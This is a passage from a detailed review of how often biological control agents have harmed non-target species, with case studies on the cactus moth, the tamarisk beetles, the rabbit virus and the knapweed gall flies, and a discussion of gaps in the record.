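To measure the fly's part in this, researchers in Massachusetts put laboratory-reared caterpillars out on trees and later collected them. Louda and colleagues report that the fly killed 81% of the cecropia moth caterpillars and 67.5% of the promethea. They suggest the true figures may be higher, because the experiments did not include the last stages of caterpillar growth.

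Parasitism was often much lower elsewhere. In Virginia, the fly parasitized 80% of luna moth caterpillars in the first generation of the year but only 20% in the second, and it parasitized fewer of the other silk moths. Most of the flies there carried parasitoids of their own, which may limit them. Promethea caterpillars also fared better in New York than in Massachusetts. On Cape Cod, 36% of the wild buck moth caterpillars in an early sample were parasitized, but a later, more thorough study found less than 10%.

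The fly clearly causes heavy, persistent losses among some silk moths in some places. It is harder to establish whether it caused the regional declines, because the moths also lost habitat and were exposed to aerial spraying against the gypsy moth. Some species with very high parasitism have survived alongside the fly for nearly a century.

The case that biological control harmed Hawaii's koa bug weakened when someone collected better data. This colourful native insect had become a standard example of such harm. The suspected causes were a parasitic fly, *Trichopoda pilipes*, and a tiny wasp that attacks eggs, both released in the early 1960s to control an invasive crop pest called the southern green stink bug. Laboratory tests at the time showed that both could develop in koa bugs. Of 107 koa bugs collected for museums between 1965 and 1995, 8% carried the fly's eggshells.

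Later researchers followed koa bugs in the field for two years and built life tables, which record how many bugs die at each life stage and why. The wasp parasitized up to 20% of eggs on an introduced tree at low elevations, but no more than 2% on the bug's native host plants higher up. Ants and a spider, which had all reached Hawaii by accident, ate 10% to 80% of the eggs. The fly parasitized an average of 7% of adults on the island of Hawaii.

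The fly may still have contributed to the koa bug's decline. At a few remote sites it parasitized 25% to 42% of adult bugs, enough to threaten a local population. Field counts made 30 years after a release also cannot show what happened in the first few years. But the evidence no longer supports the simple claim that biological control caused the decline.

The evidence of harm is much stronger for some larger animals. *Euglandina rosea*, a predatory snail brought to Hawaii to control pest snails, helped drive several native land snails extinct. The mongoose in Hawaii and the cane toad in Australia did widespread ecological damage, with little sign that they improved pest control. Neither release catalogue covers these animals, so the low rates of severe harm above do not apply to them.

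### Are specialists always safer?

The snail, the mongoose and the toad all eat many kinds of prey, and biological control practitioners now favour specialists. Some ecologists doubt that risk rises steadily with the number of species an agent can eat. An agent with only a few hosts can become extremely abundant on its target and then spread to one or two of the target's relatives. Ecologists call it apparent competition when one host harms another by feeding their shared enemy. A very broad generalist may feed on so many species that none loses much.

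Two wasps that attack the cabbage white butterfly fit the first part of this argument. *Cotesia rubecula* attacks almost nothing else, but *Cotesia glomerata* also attacks native relatives of the butterfly, and researchers have linked it to the shrinking range of one of them. The Chinese mantis, which probably reached North America by accident, fits the second part. In field experiments it affected many other insects and spiders, but no single effect was especially strong.

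This evidence is thin because it comes from nine well-studied insects, chosen by hand, and several of them were never deliberately released. *Compsilura* also counts against the argument, since it attacks more than 200 species and still kills most of the silk moth caterpillars in some places. A generalist can live on common hosts while killing a rare one, so its numbers need not fall as the rare species disappears.

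*Rhinocyllus* does not fit well as an example of a dangerous specialist either, though it is supposed to be a leading one. There was no musk thistle at Arapaho Prairie for the weevils to overflow from. The weevil also uses 22 native thistles, so it is a specialist only by comparison with an insect like *Compsilura*.

Strict specialists remain the safest choice for avoiding direct attacks on other species, because they can eat only their target. A merely narrow diet gives much less protection. Louda, Rand and colleagues (2005) similarly argue in *Assessment of ecological risks in weed biocontrol* that an agent's preferences in tests do not reliably show how much it will harm a population unless the agent is a strict specialist.

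### Why the average can mislead

Because most cases were trivial and few were serious, the typical outcome is a poor guide to total harm. A rough calculation with Suckling and Sforza's agents illustrates this. Judged by the worst effect each one had, two of their four significant agents were moderate cases, one was major and one was massive. The scale does not specify how much worse each grade is than the one below it, so this calculation uses an invented weighting in which each grade is ten times worse than the last.

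| Worst recorded effect | Agents | Harm per agent | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal | 33 | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Moderate | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Major | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Massive | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **All agents** | **512** | **22 on average** | **11,293** |

The typical agent did no recorded harm, and the typical attacker scores only 1. The average score is much higher, at 22, mostly because the cactus moth accounts for 89% of the total.

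This result is weaker if the weights rise less steeply. If each grade is three times worse than the one below it, the four significant agents cause 71% of the harm. If the grades are weighted from 1 to 5, those agents cause 25%. But few people would accept equal steps, because they make the possible loss of a species only two and a half times as bad as some chewed leaves that grow back.

Total harm is also much harder to estimate than the rate of attack. Sixty attackers among 457 agents are enough to estimate that rate to within a few percentage points. With only one massive case among 512, the true rate of such cases could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 1.1%, a thirtyfold range. Under the tenfold weights, one more case like the cactus moth would nearly double the total.

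## How often did agents cause harm in other regions or through food webs?

About one in seven agents released against weeds reached countries where nobody had deliberately released them, and about a fifth of those attacked non-target plants there. Researchers have documented only a handful of cases of harm through food webs, so no comparable rate exists.

### Spread to other countries

Hinz and colleagues found that 67 of 457 weed agents reached another country, either unaided or because someone carried them by accident. Fourteen of the 67 attacked non-targets there. Eight of these had also attacked non-targets in the country that first released them. The other six had no record of such attacks in that country, so the receiving country could not have predicted the attacks from that record.

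| Weed agents, worldwide | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached another country | 67 of 457 | 14.7% | 11.7–18.2% |
| Attacked non-targets after spreading, of those that spread | 14 of 67 | 20.9% | 12.9–32.1% |
| Attacked non-targets after spreading, of all released | 14 of 457 | 3.1% | 1.8–5.1% |
| Attacked non-targets only after spreading, of all released | 6 of 457 | 1.3% | 0.6–2.8% |

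On these numbers, weed agents that spread are no more prone to attack other plants than agents that stay put. The 20.9% rate for agents that spread is higher than the 13.1% for all weed agents, but an agent normally has to establish before it can spread, so the fairer comparison is with established agents. About 18.5% of those attacked non-targets, and the difference between 18.5% and 20.9% is well within chance.

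Hinz and colleagues also list 19 agents that reached new countries only by accident. People then collected them and spread them further because they attacked weeds. Three of the 19 have attacked non-targets.

Counting by country is crude because it includes a fly that crosses a land border by a few kilometres but misses an insect that crosses a continent without leaving the country. Pratt and Center (2011), in *Biocontrol without borders*, separate agents that crossed a political border from agents that crossed an ocean or some other barrier that people had expected to stop them. The houndstongue weevil, which moved south from Canada into the United States, belongs in the first group. The second includes *Aphytis lepidosaphes*, a scale-insect parasitoid released in California in 1948 and 1949. It has since turned up in Florida, Hawaii, Puerto Rico, El Salvador, Argentina, Turkey, Israel and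 Australia, at places where nobody released it.

### Two insects that left Florida

Most records of spread are chance finds, but Pratt and Center deliberately tracked the spread of two Australian insects. The United States had released them in Florida against *Melaleuca quinquenervia*, an Australian tree that was taking over the Everglades. They were a weevil, *Oxyops vitiosa*, released in 1997, and a psyllid (a small sap-sucking insect), *Boreioglycaspis melaleucae*, released in 2002. Between 2001 and 2008, a programme moved 3.3 million of these insects to 407 sites across Florida.

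People have planted the same tree in many other places. Pratt, Center and their collaborators checked 13 populations there between 2005 and 2011, searching the trees for 30 minutes on each visit. They found either the psyllid or the weevil at three of them. The psyllid was in Puerto Rico by January 2006 and in Los Angeles by 2009, and the weevil was on New Providence in the Bahamas by 2007.

The insects seem to have arrived on aircraft rather than by flying or drifting there themselves. They were absent from the nearest trees, on Grand Bahama (207 km from Florida) and Andros (267 km), but were found on New Providence (295 km), in Puerto Rico (1,665 km) and in Los Angeles (3,565 km). The number of direct flights from southern Florida had a detectable effect on which populations the insects reached (P = 0.03), but distance did not (P = 0.93). All three finds were close to an airport or densest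 near one. The weevil was within 4 km of Nassau's airport, which received about 14,000 flights a year from southern Florida.

That result rests on three colonised sites, and one of them is doubtful because the Los Angeles psyllids might have come directly from Australia. Several sites also had only one or two visits. Still, aircraft are a plausible route. Pratt and Center cite a survey that found insects in more than 10% of the aircraft parked at Miami. *Pathways for accidental biocontrol*, a broader study of predatory and parasitic insects intercepted in transit, reports that 25% of the intercepted species had already served as biological control agents somewhere, and that 4.6% had documented harmful effects.

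Both *Melaleuca* insects fed only on *Melaleuca* species, as tests had predicted, so whether their arrival was harmful depended on what people thought of the tree. Some land managers in Puerto Rico and the Bahamas welcomed free help against a weed they could not afford to control. In Los Angeles, where the tree is an ordinary street tree, the psyllid was a nuisance.

### The cactus moth

The same kind of accident had much worse results with the cactus moth. Australia imported *Cactoblastis cactorum* from Argentina in 1925. The moth eats only cacti, and Australia has no native prickly pears, so no native plant there was at risk. Oceans separated Australia from the countries that do have native prickly pears. The moth helped clear nearly 24 million hectares of infested land. The University of Texas notes that mass releases of cochineal bugs, which attack other parts of the plant, also helped.

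This success led people to release the moth on Nevis and other Caribbean islands in 1957. The moth's diet had not changed, but it was now a few islands from a continent with many native prickly pears.

The cactus moth reached Florida in 1989, according to *South American Cactus Moth*, a page from APHIS, the US agriculture department's plant-health agency. Inspectors had been intercepting the moth in Caribbean nursery stock since 1981, and Don't Move Firewood's *Cactus Moth* cites work suggesting that it entered more than once.

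Over the next 30 years the moth spread up the Atlantic coast to South Carolina and west along the Gulf. It had reached the area southwest of New Orleans by 2009 and Brazoria County, Texas, by 2017. Between 2017 and 2021 it advanced by as much as 30 miles a year, and by December 2024 it occupied 7.3 million acres of Texas, an area nearly the size of Belgium. Researchers have observed at least four generations a year in Texas, more than anywhere else in the moth's range. The caterpillars hollow out the pads until whole sections drop off, reducing large cacti that sheltered quail and other wildlife to scattered small plants that provide very little cover.

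Mexico has the most to lose commercially because its prickly pear trade was worth more than $200 million in 2022. EPPO's *Cactoblastis cactorum*, a distribution record from the European and Mediterranean plant protection organisation, lists the moth as eradicated in Mexico as of 2024. This shows people can sometimes remove an agent if they catch it early. However, the Texan population is still spreading towards the central and southwestern parts of the state, where prickly pear dominates the landscape.

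The Texas researchers and their partners have spent 15 years developing a parasitoid wasp to control the cactus moth, and in March 2025 they expected to begin releasing it later that year. They say it will attack only the cactus moth. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* describes two hazards of releasing any enemy of the moth. The enemy might also attack the moth's native relatives, and if it spread to Australia, it could undo the control of prickly pear there.

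Hoddle (2004), in *The Strength of Biological Control in the Battle against Invasive Pests*, argues that the moth's attacks on Florida's cacti should not count against biological control. Nobody released the moth in North America to control cacti, so in his view it is not a biological control agent there, and it predictably ate plants within its known host range. He is right about the diet, but anyone using the record to decide on a new release wants to know everything that followed from past ones. The moth would probably not have been in Nevis, or later in Florida, if people had not chosen it to control cacti. Hinz and colleagues take this view. They judge that the Caribbean release should never have happened, because its backers should have foreseen the moth's spread to the United States and because using foreign insects against native plants is unwise.

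### The tamarisk beetles

The United States relied on a different kind of barrier when it released *Diorhabda* leaf beetles against tamarisk, or saltcedar, a group of Eurasian shrubs and small trees that have taken over many western riverbanks. Open releases began in 2001. In some cage studies, up to 15% of the beetles used *Frankenia*, a native relative of tamarisk, but field tests suggested little risk to it. Follow-up work has found little evidence that the beetles use native plants more than the tests predicted.

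The southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered songbird, nests in tamarisk along some rivers where the native willows have gone. The worry was that beetles would strip the leaves from those trees in the nesting season and leave the nests without cover. The programme's planners thought day length would keep the beetles away.

*Diorhabda* beetles use day length to tell when winter is coming. The Central Asian beetles used in the first releases stopped breeding and went dormant when days fell below about 14.5 hours. In the northern states, that happens in late summer, which leaves time for two generations. Midsummer days are shorter further south, and at 38°N, about the latitude of central Utah, the longest lasts a little under 15 hours. The beetles there would go dormant in early July, with months of warm weather still to come, and most would use up their reserves before spring. The flycatcher's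 tamarisk nests were south of 38°N.

The barrier failed partly because people carried beetles across it. In 2006 they took some to the Virgin River near St. George, in southwestern Utah, and within two years beetles were defoliating tamarisk where flycatchers nested. It also failed because the beetles evolved. Near the southern edge, beetles that went dormant later, at a slightly shorter day length, could breed more and did not have to survive as long without food. Their offspring inherited the later timing. In 2012 the entomologist Dan Bean and colleagues reported that southern populations were going dormant at shorter day lengths than the beetles first released, which allowed them to live further south.

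The beetles evolved to live in a new range but kept the same diet, which fits van Klinken and Edwards's argument that agents face little pressure to add new hosts. The beetles faced much stronger pressure to change when they go dormant, because a beetle that does so two months early is likely to die. The programme had also released several strains from different regions, and some researchers worry that crosses between them could be less host-specific than their parents.

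Conservation groups sued the Department of Agriculture in 2009. In June 2010 the department issued a moratorium on using the beetles against tamarisk, in a memorandum cited by *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes*. The moratorium ended the federal programme, but the beetles kept spreading.

The evidence of harm to flycatchers is less complete than the evidence of spread. The birds can lose nests in the short run when tamarisk disappears. Over a longer period, the effect depends on whether willows grow back, and along many dammed rivers they may not unless people plant them.

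### The rabbit virus

In 1995, Australian scientists were testing the virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, then usually called rabbit calicivirus, in fenced pens on Wardang Island, off the coast of South Australia. They wanted to know how well it spread among wild rabbits before anyone decided whether to release it. The virus had shown no sign of infecting other animals in laboratory tests.

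The island and the pens were supposed to contain the virus during the trial. In October 1995 it appeared on the mainland, and within weeks it was killing rabbits far inland. The leading explanation is that flying insects spread it, since flies can pick up the virus from carcasses and carry it without being infected, and fences built to stop rabbits would not have stopped them. The Australian government approved the virus for general use in 1996, after it had already spread through much of the country.

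New Zealand decided against importing the virus in July 1997. The next month it turned up on a South Island farm, because farmers had smuggled it in and were spreading it. The title of a 1998 report by New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment called the affair a "biosecurity/bio-control fiasco".

The virus attacked its target, and many Australian landholders were delighted with the result. The failure was that the people responsible in each country did not get to decide whether and when to release it. A count of harm to other species would not include this failure, and neither do the spread figures above, which cover only agents released against weeds.

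### Farm insects in a remote forest

Agents can also spread far beyond their intended area while staying on the same island. Laurie Henneman and Jane Memmott collected 2,112 caterpillars in the Alakai Swamp, a remote and fairly pristine forest on Kauai in Hawaii, and reared each one separately to see whether a parasitoid emerged. They reared 216 parasitoids, according to the University of Bristol's *Trouble in paradise* (2001). Species introduced for biological control made up 83% of these, accidental arrivals 14% and native species 3%. Most of the biological control agents had been meant for farm pests.

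Biological control agents made up 83% of the parasitoids, but only about 179 of the 2,112 caterpillars, or 8.5%, produced one, assuming each parasitoid came from a different caterpillar. The 8.5% probably understates how many caterpillars the agents kill, because caterpillars collected early could no longer be attacked. In several moth species, about a quarter of the caterpillars carried parasitoids, enough to affect the population if nothing else compensates for the losses.

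Two years of collecting could not show whether the moths had declined. All the foreign parasitoids that Henneman and Memmott reared had arrived in Hawaii before 1945, so the most vulnerable moths may have disappeared long before the study. The lack of parasitoids from later releases also helps the case for more recent practice.

A few successful species can account for most of such an invasion. A separate survey of parasitic wasps in Hawaiian native forest found nine species introduced to control pests, and one of them, *Meteorus laphygmae*, made up 98% of the individuals. Counting species instead of individuals would have given all nine equal weight.

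### Harm without any attack on a non-target

Apparent competition, in which one species harms another by feeding their shared enemy, does not require the agent to touch a non-target at all. It happens in four steps:

1. The agent multiplies on the weed.
2. Local predators or parasitoids start eating the agent, and the extra food increases their numbers.
3. Those enemies also attack native species, and there are now more of them.
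4. The native species die faster than they can reproduce, and decline.

A simple model shows when the fourth step occurs. Suppose a native insect would grow at a rate r without the enemy, and that each enemy reduces this rate by a. With P enemies per hectare, the insect's population N changes as

dN/dt = (r − aP) N

The population falls whenever P is greater than r/a. In an invented example, r is 0.5 a year and a is 0.01, so the threshold is 50 enemies per hectare. If native prey support 30 enemies, the insect's growth rate is 0.2 and its population grows. If a new agent supports another 50, the growth rate becomes 0.5 − 0.8, or −0.3, and the population halves about every 2.3 years. The agent affects the insect only by raising P, so the insect declines even though the agent never attacks it.

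In the model, an abundant but ineffective agent is the riskiest kind because it doesn't deplete the weed it eats, so it can keep feeding predators. An agent that dies out feeds no predators, while one that works well feeds many only until the weed becomes scarce. The agent then becomes scarce too, and P drops back towards 30. Hinz and colleagues and Hoddle both regard abundant but ineffective agents as a serious concern, although Hoddle is otherwise sceptical of claims about indirect harm. He cites a comparison of 68 studies of insect mortality, which found that the most successful biological control programmes have short, simple food chains with few links to native species.

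The best-known example is the release of two gall fly species (*Urophora*) against spotted knapweed. Their larvae spend the winter inside the weed's seed heads, where deer mice eat them. Louda and Stiling wrote that the larvae had doubled or tripled the growth of mouse populations and that native mammals and plants had suffered. Hoddle objected that the original study, by Pearson and colleagues in 2000, did not show this. Mice moved into patches where larvae were plentiful and left when the larvae ran out, and the researchers concluded that something other than food was limiting breeding. Their data showed no decline in native mammals or plants. To settle the question, Hoddle wanted more than ten years of non-lethal sampling at several widely separated sites.

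Nobody has run quite that study, but later work strengthened the case. In 2006 Pearson and Callaway reported that the flies raised deer mouse numbers and, with them, the number of mice carrying antibodies to hantavirus, which can kill people. Two years later they reported that native plants produced fewer seedlings where mice had fly larvae to eat, because the mice also eat seeds. Hinz and colleagues call this indirect effect of the flies on plants second-order apparent competition. Fewer seedlings do not always mean fewer adult plants, so the long-term counts Hoddle called for are still needed.

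*Mesoclanis polana*, a South African fly whose larvae eat the seeds of bitou bush, is a clearer test of harm through food webs because it is so specialised. Australia released it against the bush in the 1990s. In 2008 Carvalheiro and colleagues compared 17 food webs, recording which insects ate the seeds of native plants and which parasitoids attacked those insects. Where the fly was more abundant, there were fewer native seed-eaters and fewer of their parasitoids, with local losses of up to 11 species. A fly this specialised is unlikely to have caused the losses by eating native seeds. It shared enemies with the native insects, so apparent competition is the most likely explanation. However, the study compared places rather than following them before and after the release, so some other difference between sites could have favoured the fly and harmed the native insects.

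Ineffective agents may also cause harm. *Unsuccessful introduced biocontrol agents can act as pollinators of invasive weeds* argues, using the example of bitou bush, that insects that fail to control a weed may help it set seed by visiting its flowers.

Hinz and colleagues left indirect effects out of their review because so few examples exist for weed agents, so their 13.1% doesn't include them. Researchers could count the agents most likely to have such effects using iBiocontrol, the online weed catalogue, starting with those graded as highly abundant but with little effect on the weed. The catalogue has 336 releases up to 2008 with high abundance. The number of candidates among them must be well below 336 because many of those agents worked.

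Effective agents also have indirect effects. Tamarisk beetles threatened flycatchers by destroying the weed they were released to control. Such habitat loss is most dangerous when control succeeds quickly and nothing replaces the weed, unlike apparent competition, which is most dangerous when control fails.

### How much could a diet test have revealed?

Host-specificity tests measure what an agent will attack, not where it will go, so they could not have predicted the spread itself in any of the 67 cases. In 53 of them, there is no recorded attack on a non-target, so a test would have had nothing to find. Diet tests could therefore have flagged at most 14 of the 67 cases (21%), and to flag all 14, testers would have had to include plants from countries where they did not plan to release the agent. For the eight agents (12% of the 67) that also attacked non-targets where they were first released,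 a good test for the original country might have been enough to raise the alarm.

Individual cases divide in much the same way. Tests could have shown that the Hawaiian parasitoids would attack many kinds of caterpillar, although people often considered this an advantage at the time of release. For the cactus moth, the missing information was about geography. For the tamarisk beetles, the rabbit virus, the gall flies and *Mesoclanis*, even a perfect diet test would have been reassuring, and the harm would still have occurred. Diet tests could therefore have warned of the harm in one or two of the six cases, but this is not a general estimate, because these cases are famous for having gone wrong.

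Regulators have been slow to consider spread to other regions. *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes* says that risk assessors do not routinely consider spread beyond the intended range. *Regulatory and policy considerations for the implementation of gene drive-modified mosquitoes* notes that applicants usually seek approval only in the country of release, and that the chance of an agent crossing a border does not normally affect the decision. North America has done somewhat better. The United States began informal reviews with Canada in 1962 and has asked both Canada and Mexico for formal comments since 1971, but Pratt and Center want it to consult Caribbean countries as well.

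They also want applicants to stop treating oceans and deserts as protection and to map every place the agent could live, using the distribution of the weed and of any other plant the agent can eat. Australian regulators have already refused one insect on such grounds, a *Longitarsus* flea beetle that researchers had proposed releasing against the weed blue heliotrope. Tests showed that the beetle could use some native plants. None of those plants grew where the weed did, but the beetle's supporters could not show that the land in between would keep it from reaching them.

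## How complete is the record?

The record probably includes most cases of serious damage to well-known plants. It omits many minor attacks, and it contains too little data on native insects to show how much biological control has harmed them.

### What New Zealand found by looking

Many records of non-target attack began as chance sightings. New Zealand is the main exception, because researchers there looked for it. *Safety in New Zealand weed biocontrol* (Paynter, Winks and colleagues, 2004) reported that four of 20 surveyed agents attacked plants other than their targets. After more agents had been surveyed, *Making weed biological control predictable, safer and more effective* (Paynter, Fowler and Groenteman, 2017) put the figure at eight of 33, or 24%. It contrasts this with Suckling and Sforza's worldwide count of 43 of 512 agents, or 8%.

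None of the eight agents causes more than minor harm, although five attack native plants. One of the five, a leaf-mining fly, attacks native clematis. A tortoise beetle released against thistles also feeds on artichokes.

The rate of non-target attack falls when the total includes agents that nobody surveyed. Hinz and colleagues note that New Zealand had released 50 weed agents by 2008, so the eight that attacked non-target plants make up 16%. Matthews et al. (2023) count 68 deliberate introductions up to 2021 and also report eight cases of attack, or 12%. If the 17 unsurveyed agents among the 50 behaved like the surveyed ones, about four of them would attack non-target plants, but the record includes no such cases. Some of the 17 may never have established, and others may be feeding on plants that nobody has checked.

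Applying the 24% rate to the rest of the world gives very different results depending on what it is applied to.

| Worldwide group | Recorded with attack | Expected at New Zealand's surveyed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents released (Suckling and Sforza) | 43 of 512 (8%) | 124 |
| Agents released (Hinz and colleagues) | 60 of 457 (13%) | 111 |
| Agents established (estimated) | 60 of about 324 (19%) | 79 |
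| Releases that established (estimated) | 122 of about 958 (13%) | 232 |

The record misses a smaller share of attacking agents than the two thirds implied by the first row. Hinz and colleagues counted 60 attackers by collating existing records, mainly from the weed catalogue and earlier reviews, so part of the gap closed without new fieldwork.

The last row is the fairest comparison. Surveyors can only study agents that are present, so their rate should be compared with the rate for established agents. Their rate also describes what each agent did in one country, whereas the worldwide rate per agent counts an attack in any country. By that comparison, the record includes about half of the releases that led to attack.

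Chance could explain even that gap. With only 33 agents, the 95% interval around New Zealand's rate runs from 12.8% to 41.0%, and the lower end is barely above the worldwide 12.7%. The eight also include two closely related St John's wort beetles that share one entry in the list of cases. Counting them as one agent lowers the rate to 7 of 32, or 22%.

New Zealand's plants could also be unusually vulnerable. Paynter and colleagues doubt this and attribute the higher rate to greater search effort, as does Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts*. Nobody can check this properly, because other regions have not published how many of their agents they have surveyed. Hawaii offers some support for the search-effort explanation. *Exotic biological control agents*, by Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, cites a 1988 survey there in which 22% of 243 agents had reports of non-target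 attack, although that figure combines agents released against weeds with agents released against insects.

Even a systematic survey can miss attacks on other plants. Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* lists the alligator weed beetle as having no observed attack on other plants, but by 2017 the beetle was one of the eight. It occasionally feeds on two relatives of the weed that botanists had not recognised as growing in New Zealand when the beetle arrived in 1981. *Safety in New Zealand weed biocontrol* (Waipara, Barton and colleagues, 2009) reports a nine-year survey of plant diseases that concentrated on close relatives of the target weeds, where attack is most likely, and left most other plants unchecked.

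Some hazards were unknown when the agent was released. In 1993, New Zealand released a sap-sucking psyllid to control Scotch broom, and it turned out to carry a bacterium then unknown to science. Researchers now worry that the bacterium could reach other plants.

### Ten harmful agents or nineteen?

Serious harm is much rarer than attack, so a few decisions about which cases to include can change the count a lot. Heimpel and Cock (2018) list ten agents that harmed native species and put the share of harmful cases at "far less than 1%". Seven did direct harm: the mongoose, the mosquitofish, the cane toad, the snail *Euglandina*, the thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus*, the fly *Compsilura* and the wasp *Cotesia glomerata*. The other three, the two knapweed gall flies and the bitou bush fly, did harm through food webs. The list includes only agents with a well-documented effect on native populations,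 which usually meant that someone had run a field experiment.

The denominator must be something like all introductions, because ten is 3.5% of the 283 successful cases that Heimpel and Cock list alongside the failures. Ten is 0.13% of the 7,713 introductions in the weed and insect catalogues combined. But this counts a harmful agent once, however many countries it harmed, while counting a harmless one once for each country where it was introduced. Dividing by the 2,852 agent species in the catalogues is more consistent and gives 0.35%.

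Suckling and Sforza count the cactus moth's damage in Florida, but Heimpel and Cock leave it out because nobody deliberately introduced the moth to the United States. Suckling and Sforza also rate the moth's damage to one cactus, *Opuntia cochenillifera*, as major on Nevis and St Kitts, where people did release the moth. Heimpel and Cock's rule would cut Suckling and Sforza's list of significant agents from four to two, since only two did their damage in places where people had deliberately introduced them.

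The list also excludes accidental arrivals, but the line between accident and release is not always clear. The thistle weevil *Larinus planus* had accidentally reached the United States by 1971. People then collected and spread it to control Canada thistle, and Canada released it deliberately in 1990.

The harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*, is harder to classify. This Asian beetle eats aphids and many other insects, including other ladybirds. People released it in the eastern United States and Canada over several decades, into the 1990s. In Europe, growers used it for augmentative biological control, which means releasing natural enemies repeatedly without expecting them to settle. It settled anyway, and in some areas it may have arrived unaided. Native ladybirds have declined on both continents.

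Heimpel and Cock exclude the beetle twice, for different reasons. In Europe, they accept that it seems to be doing harm in natural areas, but the releases there were augmentative. In the United States, the releases were of the kind they count, but they consider it unclear whether the harm extends beyond farmland. Hajek and colleagues disagree, listing the North American declines as documented in natural or semi-natural habitats. They do the same for the seven-spot ladybird, which Heimpel and Cock also exclude. Matthew Cock co-wrote both papers.

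Excluding augmentative releases is reasonable if the question is only about classical biological control. A regulator who wants to know what can happen after people release a predator would want the European case included. The denominator should then also include the species that growers can buy for augmentative use, which number more than 230.

Hajek and colleagues found measured effects on native species for eight agents released against insects and mites. Only *Compsilura* is also on Heimpel and Cock's list. The other seven are the two ladybirds and five parasitoids.

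| Agents counted as harmful | Number | Share of introductions | Share of agent species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimpel and Cock's list | 10 | 0.13% | 0.35% |
| Adding the cactus moth and both ladybirds | 13 | 0.17% | 0.46% |
| Adding *Larinus planus* | 14 | 0.18% | 0.49% |
| Adding the five parasitoids | 19 | 0.25% | 0.67% |

Some of these additions are debatable. One of the parasitoids, the fly *Bessa remota*, may have wiped out a native moth in Fiji, but a later assessment called for a full survey before drawing that conclusion. The mongoose, the fish, the toad and the snail are in neither catalogue, so strictly they should be removed from every row. The share stays below 1% in every version, but every version counts unstudied agents as harmless.

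### Would anyone have noticed?

Howarth (1991), in *Environmental impacts of classical biological control*, argued that the effects of introductions are hard to predict and that suppressing any species carries some environmental risk. On that view, a release with no recorded side effects may be one that nobody has examined. Simberloff and Stiling (1996), in *How Risky is Biological Control?*, accepted that documented harm was rare relative to the number of releases. But they argued that this did not show biological control was safe, because monitoring was minimal, especially far from release sites. Discovering harm, they wrote, usually depends on "a remarkable concatenation of events".

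How much a clean record shows depends on how likely people were to detect harm. Suppose a share h of agents does serious harm, and researchers detect and report that harm with probability d. Among agents with no report, the share that did harm is

h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)

If 10% of released agents did harm (h) and the harm was recorded for 90% of those (d), only 1.1% of the agents with clean records did harm. If d is 5%, 9.5% of them did. That is close to the 10% rate for all agents, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a clean record.

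In three papers about plants, defenders of the record argue that d is high for serious harm. Suckling and Sforza think researchers would probably have seen a plant population decline. Paynter and colleagues think it unlikely that major damage to plants has escaped notice after two decades of intensive research. Hinz and colleagues agree, at least for the countries most active in weed control.

A systematic search in New Zealand provides some evidence that serious harm to plants does not often go unnoticed. The search covered 33 agents and found additional attacks, but none caused more than minor damage. The sample is small, however, and even if 8% of agents were doing serious harm, a group of 33 would include none of them about one time in 16.

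The Platte thistle case gives more support to Simberloff and Stiling. Researchers happened to be counting the thistles already when the weevil *Rhinocyllus* arrived. Without those counts, people could easily have blamed drought or grazing for a decline in one prairie's thistles. Seed loss is hard to notice because it doesn't strip the plants bare. When the weevil reached these thistles, it had been in North America for about 25 years. Large declines in plants may well be noticed eventually, but a regulator could approve several more agents in the meantime.

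The defenders are therefore probably right about common plants in countries with many botanists. Their case is weaker for rare plants and slow losses of seed. It is also weaker for the early releases, because few people counted native plants before those agents arrived.

**Obscure insects.** The same argument largely fails for insects. Very few introductions against insects have any field data on the agent's hosts, and measuring a decline takes much more work than identifying hosts. Well-known cases of suspected harm involve giant silk moths and a colourful bug that people were already collecting for museums. Fewer people look for small brown moths, so one could have disappeared unnoticed.

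Another example from New Zealand is a parasitic fly, *Trigonospila brevifacies*, introduced in the 1960s to control caterpillars on fruit trees. Munro and Henderson later reared native caterpillars from forests and reported in 2002 that the fly had become the leading parasitoid of all but one of the moth species they studied. It accounted for 16% to 80% of the parasitism and shared hosts with 13 native parasitoids. Nobody had expected the fly to dominate in the forest, though these findings do not prove that any moth or native parasitoid declined.

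Economic interest also affects what people notice. A native American wasp, *Praon pequadorum*, once accounted for up to 42% of the parasitism of pea aphids. After people introduced a competing wasp, *Aphidius ervi*, in 1959, the native wasp fell to very low levels. Entomologists had good reason to study the parasitoids of pea aphids because pea aphids damage alfalfa, but few people have that reason to study the parasitoids of a harmless native aphid.

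*Food Webs, Risks of Alien Enemies and Reform of Biological Control* (Strong and Pemberton, 2001) describes a campaign against the Russian wheat aphid that released more than 8.5 million invertebrates in North America over 15 years, including over a million ladybirds of 12 species new to the continent. Researchers did little to study the possible effects on other species.

Hajek and colleagues write that critics of biological control blame the lack of evidence about insects on a lack of sampling, while some supporters take it to mean that the effects are trivial. Hajek and colleagues defend biological control, but they expect closer study to find more effects, at least within particular habitats. They add that this is equally true of the invasive insects that biological control is meant to suppress.

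Missing data can also make biological control look worse than it is, as happened with the koa bug until researchers followed the insect in the field.

### Who is counting, and what both sides accept

Many of the people who compile this record work in biological control. Hinz and Cock work for CABI, an international organisation that develops biological control agents. Sforza works at a biological control laboratory of the US Department of Agriculture, and Paynter's team works at Landcare Research, which runs New Zealand's weed programme. Many critics come from conservation or academic ecology. Kayri Havens, for example, works at a botanic garden.

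Knowing whether a writer is a practitioner or a conservationist helps when a judgement call affects a total, though it doesn't settle who is right. Practitioners have reason to call the cactus moth an invasive species, and conservationists have reason to treat a few bad cases as typical. Thomas and Willis (1998), in *Biocontrol*, complained that advocates often dismissed evidence of harm while critics offered few workable solutions. Messing and Wright thought both sides rarely had convincing evidence.

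Findings that go against their authors' interests deserve extra weight. Practitioners produced the 24% rate for New Zealand, and Hinz and colleagues reported more sustained attack than they had expected from earlier reviews. On the other side of the debate, Simberloff and Stiling conceded that documented harm was rare.

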